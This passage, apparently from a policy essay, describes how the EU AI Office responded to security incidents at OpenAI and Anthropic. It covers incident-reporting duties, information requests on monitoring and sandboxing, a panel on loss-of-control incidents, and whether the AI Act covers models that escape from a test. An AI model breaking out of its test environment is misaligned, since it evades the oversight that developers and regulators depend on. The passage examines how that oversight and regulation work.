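The uncertainty soon mattered again, in a security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on it. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. An airline's confidential reporting system avoids much of this problem because staff can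 report a hazard before anyone has decided its legal category.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office's first formal requests for information in August covered security and safety as well as copyright. Mätzler adds that the office launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and that it appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These steps give the office some information that doesn't come from developers' own reports.

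By October the office was asking about the kind of failure that had occurred in July. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the office's requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor advanced models.

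*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. An aviation inspector would ask a question similar to the last one about an SMS, to check whether the company had learned anything. The Commission is supplying some of the organisational scrutiny that the Code's text lacks, although only after several break-ins.

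The office may not be able to check the answers easily. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They call for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

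According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic also raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Code's preamble explicitly includes development before release, but the Commission's powers come from the Act, and a voluntary code can't extend them. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could demand a thorough account of GPT-5.6 Sol as a product but would have much less power over an experiment with a more capable model that OpenAI never intended to sell.
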